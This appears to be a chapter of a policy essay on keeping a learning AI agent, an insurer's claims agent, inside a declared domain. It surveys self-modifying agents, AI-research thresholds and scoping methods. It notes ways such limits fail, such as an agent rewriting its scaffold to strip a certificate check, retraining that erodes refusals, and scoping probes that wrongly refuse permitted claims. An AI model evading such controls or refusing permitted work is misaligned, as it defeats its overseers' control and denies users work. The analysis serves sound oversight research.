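Skill at using memory may carry over to new tasks more reliably than the memories themselves. *MemComposer* (2026) describes a program that learns which memories to give an agent and in what order. After training only on retail customer service, it handled airline and telecom requests about as well as versions trained on those requests. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), a similar program that had practised on household tasks became stable after 17 science tasks, compared with 34 without that practice, though its final score was only a point higher. An insurer's agent that had learned to manage its notes well could learn a new line of work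 faster, even if it had no relevant notes at the start.

### Skills that help and skills that harm

Many agents also use skills, which are short instruction manuals for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills that models write for themselves in five domains: household tasks, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and calling software tools. Six models attempted practice tasks, five models distilled each set of attempts into a skill, and the first six then used these skills on new tasks.

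The skills improved results in 75% of the combinations and worsened them in 25%. They worsened results in 13% of combinations for spreadsheets and software repair, but in 47% for household tasks. Skills distilled only from failed attempts did worst. A model's ability poorly predicted the quality of the skills it wrote. GPT-5.4 was the best at spreadsheets without a skill to follow, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote helped the six models least on average.

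The better skills tended to include explanations of how a task goes wrong, specific steps and bans on particular risky actions. A good spreadsheet skill, for instance, included an instruction to enter calculated values because some programs do not evaluate formulas. That instruction would not help with kitchen tasks. But Huang and colleagues tested each skill only in the domain it came from, so their results do not measure how skills affect tasks in other domains.

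Their findings and those of Kim and colleagues suggest a way to limit it, because concrete advice seems to work best in the domain where it was learned, while general advice seems to work best in other domains. The insurer could therefore tell its agent to write only concrete notes about motor claims, which might keep much of the benefit and carry less into other work. However, neither team tested the same notes both inside and outside the domain they came from. The difference may also be small. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, Kim and colleagues' most general insights scored only 1.1 points higher than their most specific ones.

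### Automatic changes to the scaffold

An AI system can also redesign the scaffold. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write programs that organised the work of a weaker model, GPT-3.5. A program might generate several draft answers, have simulated experts criticise them and combine the best. GPT-4 tested each program, added it to an archive and used the archive to write the next one.

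After 30 rounds on maths problems, the best design scored 53.4%, while the best handmade design scored 39.0%. The top three maths designs, used unchanged on a reading test, scored 70.4 to 71.9 out of 100. The best handmade design scored 65.8 on that test and a design developed for reading scored 79.4, so the maths designs achieved a third to nearly half of the gain from developing a design for reading. They brought no clear gain on a broad test of knowledge, perhaps because criticising a draft can catch slips but can't supply missing facts.

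Later work has also found that tuning a scaffold on one kind of task improves results unevenly on others. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold tuned on financial tasks raised the score on them from 60.0% to 76.7%. Its main gains elsewhere were on a law benchmark and a test of refusing harmful requests. The law result matters to the insurer because law is close to contract disputes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports no clear gain on unrelated tasks from a scaffold tuned on three problems in system optimisation. The scaffold's new rules, such as trying a bigger change when progress stalls, sounded general, so general wording alone does not ensure that advice helps on other tasks.

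In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found spillover between tasks that a test given straight after practice would miss. Their system has one part that does the tasks and another that rewrites the program, including itself. When the system had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, it scored zero at grading olympiad maths. After 50 rounds of adapting to grading, it scored 63.0%, while a system without the earlier practice typically still scored zero after the same number of rounds. Moving only the rewriting part to a fresh system produced almost all of the gain.

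The practice mainly made the system learn faster. An unpractised system given 200 rounds and allowed to improve its rewriting part reached 61.0%, not significantly below the 64.0% of a practised one. But an auditor who tested the practised system only once on grading would have recorded no gain. The insurer could reduce this risk by letting the agent's notes change while keeping the program that writes and selects them fixed.

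### Reading, sorting and deleting notes

Limits are easier to enforce on notes than on weights, but reading a note does not show how much it will help. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would produce better results. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, close to chance, and only 15.8% of the time when the results differed by at least five points. With a list of criteria for useful skills, it was right 73.8% of the time, but the criteria came from pairs in the same experiment, so accuracy on new skills may be lower. The model was judging results in each skill's own domain, and predicting effects in other domains is probably no easier.

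Sorting notes by subject has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues mapped the memories in their study by textual similarity, workflows clustered by benchmark, but insights from different benchmarks were mixed together. A note about listing what the photographs cannot show might have come from motor claims, household claims or a murder inquiry. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists how to distinguish general memories from context-bound ones as an open question.

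The insurer would therefore have to record each note's source when the agent writes it. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a system that labels every entry, keeps a chain of records back to its origin and allows no sharing without permission. Agents also write new memories from old ones, so the new memories have to keep the old labels. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. If the agent merges a motor note with a household note, the result needs both labels and has to stay out of a store reserved for motor claims. *Always-On Agents* (2026) states that writing to shared memory must never silently widen an entry's scope.

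Without records of where stored information came from, deleting the original leaves copies behind. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let its memory system write a summary, and then deleted the original message. In their main test, a single question recovered the code about two thirds of the time. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the message, they recovered nothing, but this relied on complete records of where each summary came from. *MemCut* (2026) used secrets that could be inferred from scattered clues. After a model chose further entries to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered.

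Both experiments tested facts. A working habit that the agent has restated in a hundred notes may be harder to remove than a code. But the insurer can always empty the whole store, which returns the agent to its release state if the weights and scaffold have not changed. A retrained model can also be restored from an earlier saved copy, but it then loses everything it has learned since. If the agent's notes are well labelled, the insurer can remove what came from one source and keep the rest.

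### A store for motor claims only

The insurer could accept notes only from motor claims and load them only for motor claims. The restriction on loading guarantees that the agent gets no better at other tasks, whereas retraining would not guarantee this. If someone gives the agent a tax return, for example, it works with the same weights and instructions as at release.

The guarantee depends on the check that opens the store. If that check looks only for a motor policy number, a manager could put a contract dispute in a motor file and the agent would handle it using all its notes. People can also copy the notes for use with other models. Kim and colleagues found that notes written by one model raised other models' scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points on a single attempt. A rule would therefore have to control access to the store as well as the agent's work.

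Accepting notes only from motor claims loses nothing if the insurer has one agent and one line of business, but it excludes useful experience if the insurer also has agents for household and travel claims, or if a supplier pools experience from many customers. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), agents gained 9.4 points when they could draw on both private and shared memories, but 6.2 when each store served one user and one agent. On datasets new to the agent, the gain was only 3.0 points with separate stores, compared with 6.9 to 8.6 for most of the mixed designs. The stores were separated by user and agent, not by domain, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a domain limit would reduce the gains.

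Kim and colleagues came closer to comparing domains. On three benchmarks, a method using 97 memories from the benchmark under test raised the average from 58.4% to 60.1%, while their own method, using 431 memories from other benchmarks, raised it to 63.0%. The difference can't be attributed to the source of the memories alone, because the methods also differed and larger stores generally did better. A motor department with tens of thousands of claims would have enough notes to fill a large store of its own. Keeping memories separate can even improve results. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), filtering memories by scope before searching them worked better on web tasks than searching a single pool.

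The limit would probably do little harm in an established line of work. The memory gain of more than 20 points that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured came entirely from earlier tasks in the same environment. The limit would hurt the insurer more on new kinds of claim, such as the first claims for damaged electric car batteries, where its motor agent had little experience and another department's notes might have helped.

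A stricter rule could also remove general advice from the motor store, so that nothing in it would be useful elsewhere. This might reduce performance much more. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold for writing secure programs that keeps general parts separate from those made for one benchmark. General parts developed on one benchmark raised the score on another from 46.7% to 70.0%, while a scaffold developed on that second benchmark reached 76.7%. General advice alone could provide more than three quarters of the improvement. If motor claims are similar, the insurer would do better to keep the general notes and guard access to the store.

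## Whether coding and research skills count as inside the domain

Some of those general notes will be about programming, because agents do much of their office work by writing code. To compare forty repair invoices, the claims agent writes a short program that reads the files, adds up the labour hours and marks any garage that charges far more than the rest. It might keep the program for the next claim. The declaration "settling motor insurance claims" does not specify whether the agent is allowed to get better at writing such programs.

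The question of whether coding counts as inside the domain arises in almost every declared domain, because agents for bookkeepers, hospitals and laboratories work through scripts and spreadsheets. But people also build and improve AI systems by writing code. If a rule counts coding as part of every job, agents in thousands of products could practise the skill that bans on self-improvement are meant to restrict. If it excludes coding, agents lose a tool they need for permitted work.

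### Code in the initial training data

Counting coding as inside a domain would greatly weaken the limit if learning to code made models better at everything. Early evidence suggested it might. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 small models from scratch on different mixtures of text and code. Models that started on an even mixture and then continued on mostly text scored 8.2% higher than text-only models on natural-language reasoning and about 4% higher on factual knowledge, in relative terms. Models that started on code alone scored slightly higher on reasoning than those that started on the mixture, but well below them on factual knowledge.

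Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, defined code more strictly and got a different result. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they separated standalone programs from texts that mix code with explanation, such as a worked calculation in finance. They then removed only the standalone programs and replaced them with more of the remaining data. The model trained with the programs was much better at programming, but it scored 14% lower on maths on average. It scored no lower on school problems, but 23% lower on competition problems and 47% lower on olympiad problems. Part of the loss occurs because programs displace other material when the amount of training data is fixed.

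The two results are compatible. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown as code, and pages in those formats contain a lot of ordinary knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suspect that mixtures of code and explanation produced much of the earlier gain, but they kept those mixtures in both of their models, so they did not measure the effect directly.

Results from other experiments are also mixed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance* reports that more code helped on compositional tasks, which require combining familiar parts in new ways. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), the effect of code differed even between similar tests. For a model with a billion weights, a larger share of code correlated with lower scores on one test of whether a sentence follows from another (−0.68) and slightly higher scores on a second such test (0.25).

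A regulator therefore need not assume that getting better at programming makes an agent better at everything. But these experiments all concern initial training, whereas the insurer adapts a model that can already program. The claims agent's programs would also be mixed, with a few lines of arithmetic inside a long explanation of who owes what. If Zhao and colleagues are right, practice on such programs is more likely to improve reasoning elsewhere.

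### From small changes to whole systems

Once a model can program, practice at some kinds of coding can make it better at many others. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change an existing software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a finished result in a command-line environment. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the result passed, or zero if the model broke part of a project that had worked before.

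| Test | What the tasks ask for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in existing projects | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Adding larger features to existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks, from system administration to data science | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Longer tasks in seven fields, including machine learning and hardware | 1.4% | 12.1% |
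| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems, which may take an expert up to 400 hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Each score after training comes from a single run, and SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks. The model completed one of them before training and five after. Chance could explain the gain on either SWE-Marathon or SWE-Bench Pro alone, but probably not the whole pattern. The gain was smallest on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format matches the training, and largest on the multi-hour builds, which were unlike anything in the training.

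Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts, one from the original model and one from the trained model, at tasks that only the trained model solved. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework feature. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed them all. Another task asked for a program to decompress files, with no reference program to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make test files and see whether it got the originals back. Its training had included no compressors. The researchers conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than any subject.

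The Surge AI group that found gains in software after office training also produced this study, and it has the same commercial interest here. All six tests cover software work, so they don't measure how the training affected the reading of contracts. The results are still a problem for anyone who hopes to admit only a small part of coding, because an insurer that declared only "scripts for processing invoices" could not rely on its agent remaining poor at building whole programs.

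The same data can still improve one kind of coding and worsen another in initial training. Zhao and colleagues found that including maths data raised competition programming scores by 37% but lowered scores by 17% on a test that involves working out what a program does.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The link between coding and self-improvement is most direct in an agent that edits its own program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes such an agent, built on the premise that getting better at coding also makes an agent better at modifying itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the researchers used tests instead.

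The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring, though a weak version can still become the ancestor of a strong one.

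After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model's weights never changed. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

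In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not feed back into the process. Progress was good at first and then tapered off. For coding tasks, this supports the premise that getting better at the task makes an agent better at editing its own code. The premise is doubtful for other tasks. *Hyperagents* points out that an agent does not get better at editing its own code by improving at writing poetry.

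The Hyperagents system drops the premise by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications. On Polyglot, it did about as well as its predecessor, rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. It was also run on two other tasks together, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a walking robot. Its accuracy on the papers rose from zero to 71%, though some of that gain came only from learning to answer in the required form. The predecessor, which used a procedure the researchers had written for coding, typically stayed at zero.

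The agent worked on papers and robots, but it made every improvement to itself by writing code. It built a program to track its own performance and a memory of what had worked, and this practice in improving itself later helped it with maths grading. A declaration that lists only non-programming tasks therefore does not keep an agent from practising self-modification if it may edit its scaffold. However, the underlying model stayed frozen, people fixed the tasks, and the experiment did not show self-improvement that keeps accelerating.

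*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the record of all of an agent's descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so an auditor has no pause between versions to test it.

### Literature, trials and machine learning

Some research skills are closer to AI development than others. The claims agent might search medical journals to find out how long whiplash symptoms last. Finding and weighing papers is much the same in any subject, so this skill would carry over to papers on AI. But the skill alone isn't enough to build anything, and the insurer can restrict the agent to a medical library.

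The agent might also design an experiment to test whether asking drivers for a second photograph reduces disputes. It would have to divide claims into two groups at random, decide how many it needs and choose the measure of success before seeing the results. An engineer who compares two ways of training a model follows the same steps. Getting better at designing experiments would therefore be useful to an AI laboratory, but someone would still have to build and run the models.

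Suppose finally that the agent trains a small image model to estimate repair costs from photographs, tries ten versions and keeps the most accurate. This is small-scale AI development, but its purpose is clearly inside the declared domain. The same overlap occurs in more advanced work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. A ban on all machine-learning experiments would forbid such work in every scientific domain.

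In Mateusz's sketch of a laboratory assistant, a trustworthy outside party, such as a person or an automated system without AI, must assess each experiment before the assistant runs it. Wet laboratories have natural points for this check because somebody has to supply the chemicals. But an agent with a command line and a spare processor can start training a model without asking anyone, so the insurer would have to block training jobs by default and approve them one by one.

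### Thresholds for AI research

The leading AI companies already treat AI research as an ability that needs its own limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, sets a threshold for it. The threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly the main reason.

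Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computation normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective. Researchers who get twice as much done would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

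OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a set of tests for the High level of AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol as below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both models have the top rating, Critical, for cybersecurity, which also depends heavily on coding skill. These ratings weakly suggest that AI research ability can be measured separately from software skill, though two models with nearly equal scores can fall on either side of a threshold.

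None of these thresholds would restrain a claims agent, which could become several times better at machine learning and still be far from able to replace a research staff. The thresholds also apply to a model's overall level or a whole company's pace, whereas a declared domain needs a limit on how much one adaptation can change the model.

### Four ways to draft the rule

The insurer and its regulator could exclude coding altogether. The company's engineers would give the agent a calculator, a price table and a fixed program for reading invoices, and the agent could not run programs it wrote itself. Campaigners such as ControlAI, who want to prohibit self-improvement, would probably like this draft because an inspector can check it quickly. But coding ability can rise without any coding, as it did after the office training by Ritchie and colleagues. Supporters can reply that an agent with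 no means of running programs cannot act on the extra ability, though this is only true until somebody puts the same model into another scaffold. Routine claims would suffer little because they repeat the same calculations, but after a hailstorm the agent would have to wait for an engineer to write a new tool.

Software suppliers would prefer to count all coding as inside the domain. They could point out that nobody has found a stable line between invoice scripts and other programs, so any narrower rule would be arbitrary. But the results of Mehta and colleagues also count against this position, because permission to improve at coding would then cover skills used to build AI. The suppliers' best reply is that writing invoice scripts teaches a claims agent little that leading models cannot already do, and that an insurer cannot train a frontier model. This reply is convincing for a single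 insurer, but much less so for a supplier that pools the coding experience of thousands of customers and trains its next model on it.

A regulator might instead count coding as inside the domain and let it improve freely, as long as the agent's scores on tests of AI research rose by no more than, say, two points. An inspector would ask the agent to speed up a training program, reproduce a published result or find the fault in a failed training run, and would repeat the tests after each round of learning. AI companies that already run such tests would find this rule easy to accept.

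However, tests of AI research consist largely of programming, so ordinary progress in coding could use up the allowance. An agent can also get better at improving agents without the improvement showing on any single task, as happened in *Hyperagents*.

An inspector could get around the second difficulty by including a measure from the same experiment, improvement@k, among the tests. An agent gets k attempts to produce better versions of another agent, and improvement@k is how much the best version gains over the original. This would be slow and expensive, since a single 80-round run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks.

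The remaining draft would allow code only as a means of producing outputs in the domain. The agent could write any program that helped it settle its current claim. The program would run in a sealed environment, with no access to the agent's own code or to training jobs, and the insurer's software would delete it when the claim closed. If a program seemed worth keeping, an engineer would review it first. Drexler's idea of starting each task from the same checkpoint is similar. The insurer would probably favour this draft because it keeps the agent useful.

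Its weakness is that it limits only how the agent uses its coding skill. The agent still gets plenty of practice at coding, and if the insurer trains the weights on closed claims, the skill will remain after the programs are gone. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 also restrict use without removing ability. *Behold Mythos!* describes classifiers that flag requests about building cutting-edge AI, which the system then refuses or passes to a weaker model. Fable 5 still has the ability because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The safeguards also needed adjusting, since the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) indicates that the company revised them within days of release.

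The insurer has a good reply if its agent learns only through notes in a guarded store, because what the agent learns about programming then stays there with everything else. The draft needs an explicit rule that the photograph model counts as a training job and requires approval. Otherwise, the agent could do AI development and justify it as a way to lower bumper costs.

The last of the four drafts seems best for the claims agent, because it costs little and the insurer can check it from logs. If a supplier also retrains the weights on its customers' work, the supplier should face the ceiling on AI research tests, because large gains in coding could build up in those weights.

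### When the domain is software engineering

Most of these options are unavailable when the declared domain is software engineering itself. A coding product can't exclude code, and allowing code only as a means to permitted outputs restricts nothing when every output is code. Mateusz's entry for such an agent requires skill at software and forbids self-improvement, which leaves banning certain uses and perhaps capping scores on certain tests.

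A developer can enforce a ban on an agent editing its own program by keeping that program where the agent cannot write to it. But the best changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine were ordinary software jobs, such as letting a user view a file by line numbers. A customer could ask a coding agent to make that change in another agent's code, and the request would look like any other. If the customer were an AI company, nearly all of its requests might serve to improve AI. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict which customers the agent serves or which projects it may open, and a customer can disguise both.

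A two-point ceiling on gains in AI research would leave a software agent little room to improve at its own job. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, the model gained 12.4 points on adding features to software and 10.7 on Terminal-Bench 3, which mixes machine learning with other fields. If scores on AI research tests rose as much as those on Terminal-Bench 3, and all scores rose in proportion, the agent would reach the ceiling after gaining 2.3 points on adding features. A regulator could raise the ceiling to let useful products improve, but each extra point in software would then bring almost a point in AI research.

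## Attempts to keep a general model inside a domain

A ceiling on test scores can stop training early, but it doesn't make the learning narrower. Researchers have also tried to confine general models more directly. Some methods restrict a model's answers without changing its abilities, while others aim to prevent the model from having abilities outside the domain. Most of this work concerns models that stop changing at release, so the insurer has to ask whether each method would still work after a year of learning from claims.

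### Training a model to refuse other work

The easiest way to keep a model inside a domain is a system prompt, a standing instruction that forbids everything outside it. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this with five methods that need training. They drew tasks from a large public collection and grouped them by kind, such as judging the tone of a film review, summarising an article or working out what a described function returns. In each experiment they permitted some kinds and forbade others, and usually trained on about 2,000 examples of each. They then tested the model on kinds of request left out of the training.

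Fine-tuning taught the model to imitate correct answers to permitted requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to forbidden ones. Preference training used the same material in pairs and taught the model which reply in each pair to prefer. A method called Circuit Breakers keeps the model's internal activity steady for permitted requests and changes it so much for forbidden ones that the model can no longer produce a sensible answer. Yunis and colleagues also tried fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers. Their remaining method, the probe, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate network to allow or block each request based on the model's internal activity.

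The table gives results for a model with 7 billion weights. One setting permitted six kinds of language task, and the other permitted maths problems and program execution. The unfamiliar requests included general knowledge questions and everyday requests, such as for recipes.

| Method | Language tasks permitted: wrongly refused | Language tasks permitted: unfamiliar requests refused | Maths and programs permitted: wrongly refused | Maths and programs permitted: unfamiliar requests refused |
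|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

With only a system prompt, the model did most of the unfamiliar tasks it was given. Fine-tuning was even worse in the first setting. The model had learned to recognise the forbidden kinds of request it was trained on and refused 95% of them, but a request for a recipe resembled none of them. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked best when the forbidden examples covered many kinds of request, while Circuit Breakers did relatively well when they covered few. The insurer could easily collect thousands of forbidden examples from its household and travel departments, but an agent fine-tuned on them might still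 write recipes.

The probe and Circuit Breakers caught most unfamiliar requests, but in the first setting the probe also rejected 19% of permitted ones, which for the insurer would mean nearly one motor claim in five. Circuit Breakers were hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could greatly alter their results. The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. Newer products follow standing instructions more closely, so the insurer's system prompt would probably do better than 42%.

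Yunis and colleagues could also draw quite fine boundaries, for example by letting a model summarize news but not other texts. That is encouraging for an insurer that wants to separate motor claims from household claims.

None of this stops the agent from getting better at household claims, and later training may weaken the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used Circuit Breakers to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology and found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made them ineffective. Weekly retraining on motor claims might do the same to an agent's refusals. A probe has a similar problem because it depends on the internal activity of one particular set of weights. The insurer would have to redo and retest the scoping after every update to the weights. Most of this work would be unnecessary if the agent learned only through notes.

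### A guarantee that covers every prompt

A refusal rate comes from the requests that someone thought to test. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proposed a mathematical guarantee instead. They divide all possible texts into those inside the target domain and those outside it. From the texts outside, they pick a forbidden set F, which leaves out harmless nonsense. A system M has a domain certificate at level ε if, for every prompt x and every answer y in F,

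M(y | x) ≤ ε

Here M(y | x) is the probability that the system answers prompt x with exactly y. "Every prompt" includes prompts that a user has crafted to get around a refusal. Nobody can list all of F, so Emde and colleagues check the certificate on a finite sample of forbidden answers.

Their method, called VALID, uses two models. L is the large general model. G is a small guide model that has trained from scratch on text from the domain and nothing else. The system handles each prompt as follows:

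1. L writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system works out how probable that answer was for L, given the prompt, and how probable it is for G, which never sees the prompt.
3. If L(y | x) is no more than 2^(kN) times G(y), the system releases the answer. The insurer chooses k, and a smaller k is stricter.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts the system abstains.

For every prompt, the system then satisfies

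M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

In the proof, an answer that fails the comparison has probability zero because the system never returns it. For an answer that passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so any one attempt produces it with at most that probability. Making T attempts raises that chance by at most a factor of T.

Suppose the insurer sets k to 5 and allows one attempt. L generates a 20-token answer about tax, and G, which was trained only on motor claims, assigns its tokens an average probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2^(−10). G(y) is then 2^(−200), so the bound is 2^(100) × 2^(−200) = 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). For a 4-token answer with the same average probability, the bound is weaker, at about one in a million. If the answer is about a dented door and G assigns its tokens an average probability of 1 in 8, the bound is far above 1 and excludes nothing, as it should for an answer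 inside the domain. But a letter about a burglary may read so much like a motor letter that G assigns its tokens an average probability of 1 in 32. The bound is then exactly 1, so the certificate offers no protection.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, using an L with 8 billion weights, a G with 184 million, and a forbidden sample of questions and answers on other subjects. Without restriction, the system scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. With a certificate at ε = 10^(−5) it scored 66.7%, because it rejected some correct answers, and at 10^(−10) it scored 47.7%. They also tested it on Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. One of the forbidden texts for Shakespeare was an old Bible, chosen for its similar language. Still, no pair of allowed and forbidden domains was as close as two lines of insurance.

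Emde and colleagues show how a company might choose ε by imagining a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so the tolerable probability is about 3 in a billion, and they suggest an ε of roughly 10^(−9). This is a little optimistic, because the certificate limits each forbidden answer separately. A million different forbidden answers, each with a probability of 10^(−9), could together appear once in every thousand requests. They acknowledge that a bound on the total is impractical to calculate. Judging by the medical benchmark, even their suggested level would remove a large part of the system's usefulness.

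For an agent that keeps learning, VALID has an advantage over every form of scoping that Yunis and colleagues tried, because L does not appear in its bound. The insurer can retrain L on claims every week, or replace it with a newer model, and the certificate still holds as long as G, k and T stay the same. Notes can't break the certificate either, because they reach the model as part of the prompt and the bound covers every prompt. The insurer would have to keep the comparison step out of the agent's reach, though, since an agent that rewrites its scaffold could remove it.

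However, a frozen G trained on petrol cars would assign a low probability to the first claims for damaged electric car batteries, and the system would reject good answers about them. The insurer could retrain G on recent motor claims and calculate a new certificate. An auditor would then have to examine only the small guide model and its training files, which is much easier than examining the agent.

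VALID also has gaps because G evaluates an answer without the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but could give the same answer when asked how often to shower. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers.

Code is a harder problem. If the claims agent may write programs, G has to be trained on programs, and a script that compares invoices uses much the same commands as scripts for tasks outside the domain. G would therefore assign fairly high probability to many programs outside the domain, which would raise the bound. A program can also produce text or take actions when it runs, and G would never evaluate them. The certificate also limits only the system's output, so L itself may still become excellent at contract disputes.

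### Narrow models from the start

A model that lacks an ability doesn't need to be trained to refuse to use it. The obvious way to get such a model is to train it on the domain alone, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 37.5 million weights, tiny by current standards, that was trained on 60,000 generated problems about the bending of machine shafts, each with a computed and checked solution. On new problems of the same kind, all its answers had the right structure and passed the numerical checks. When asked about history or literature, it produced repetitive, incoherent text.

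They tried such questions only informally, and did not compare the model with a general one that had received the same training. Their domain is also unusually convenient because shaft problems follow from equations. A program can therefore generate as many correct examples as needed, which it could not do for drivers' accounts of collisions.

In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found a reason why training only on a domain may fail. They trained small networks to tell whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks involved four positions each, and a composite task involved all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite one within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone did. The successful networks probably learned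 the four simple answers first and then combined them, which is far easier than learning the sixteen-position task directly.

Michaud and colleagues call the composite task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad range of text. Motor claims seem closer to the composite task because they combine reading, arithmetic and some law. A model trained only on claim files might never learn these skills well.

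If breadth is necessary for learning, a developer could still train broadly and cut away the unwanted abilities afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this first on networks that had learned two families of number tasks. They pruned the units that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. Some skill in the other family often survived or came back after a little retraining, and the amount that survived varied between networks. When they first trained the network further on the wanted family, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, they could not recover the unwanted skill afterwards.

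They then pruned a language model with a billion weights to specialise it in Python code, and retrained it briefly to repair the damage. For a given size and amount of data, this gave better results than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. But after some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model's Python skill was not confined to particular parts, because careful pruning should then have had a clear advantage.

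Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the models may have become narrow or may only have become smaller. The researchers expect narrowing to work if a model's generality comes from many separate mechanisms, each for its own task, and to be difficult if it comes mostly from a single algorithm. These two cases correspond to Epoch AI's contingent and deep worlds, and the result with random pruning is slight evidence for the deep world.

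### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A less drastic method is to keep the broad initial training but filter out text on selected subjects. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. Their filter used a keyword list to flag documents. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

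When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer on its own, they did no better than chance on the stand-in questions. Filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Unlike Circuit Breakers, it also withstood further training on Wikipedia articles, which did not improve the models' performance on the removed subject. This is good evidence that ordinary learning does not restore knowledge of a missing subject, at least when the training material doesn't contain that subject.

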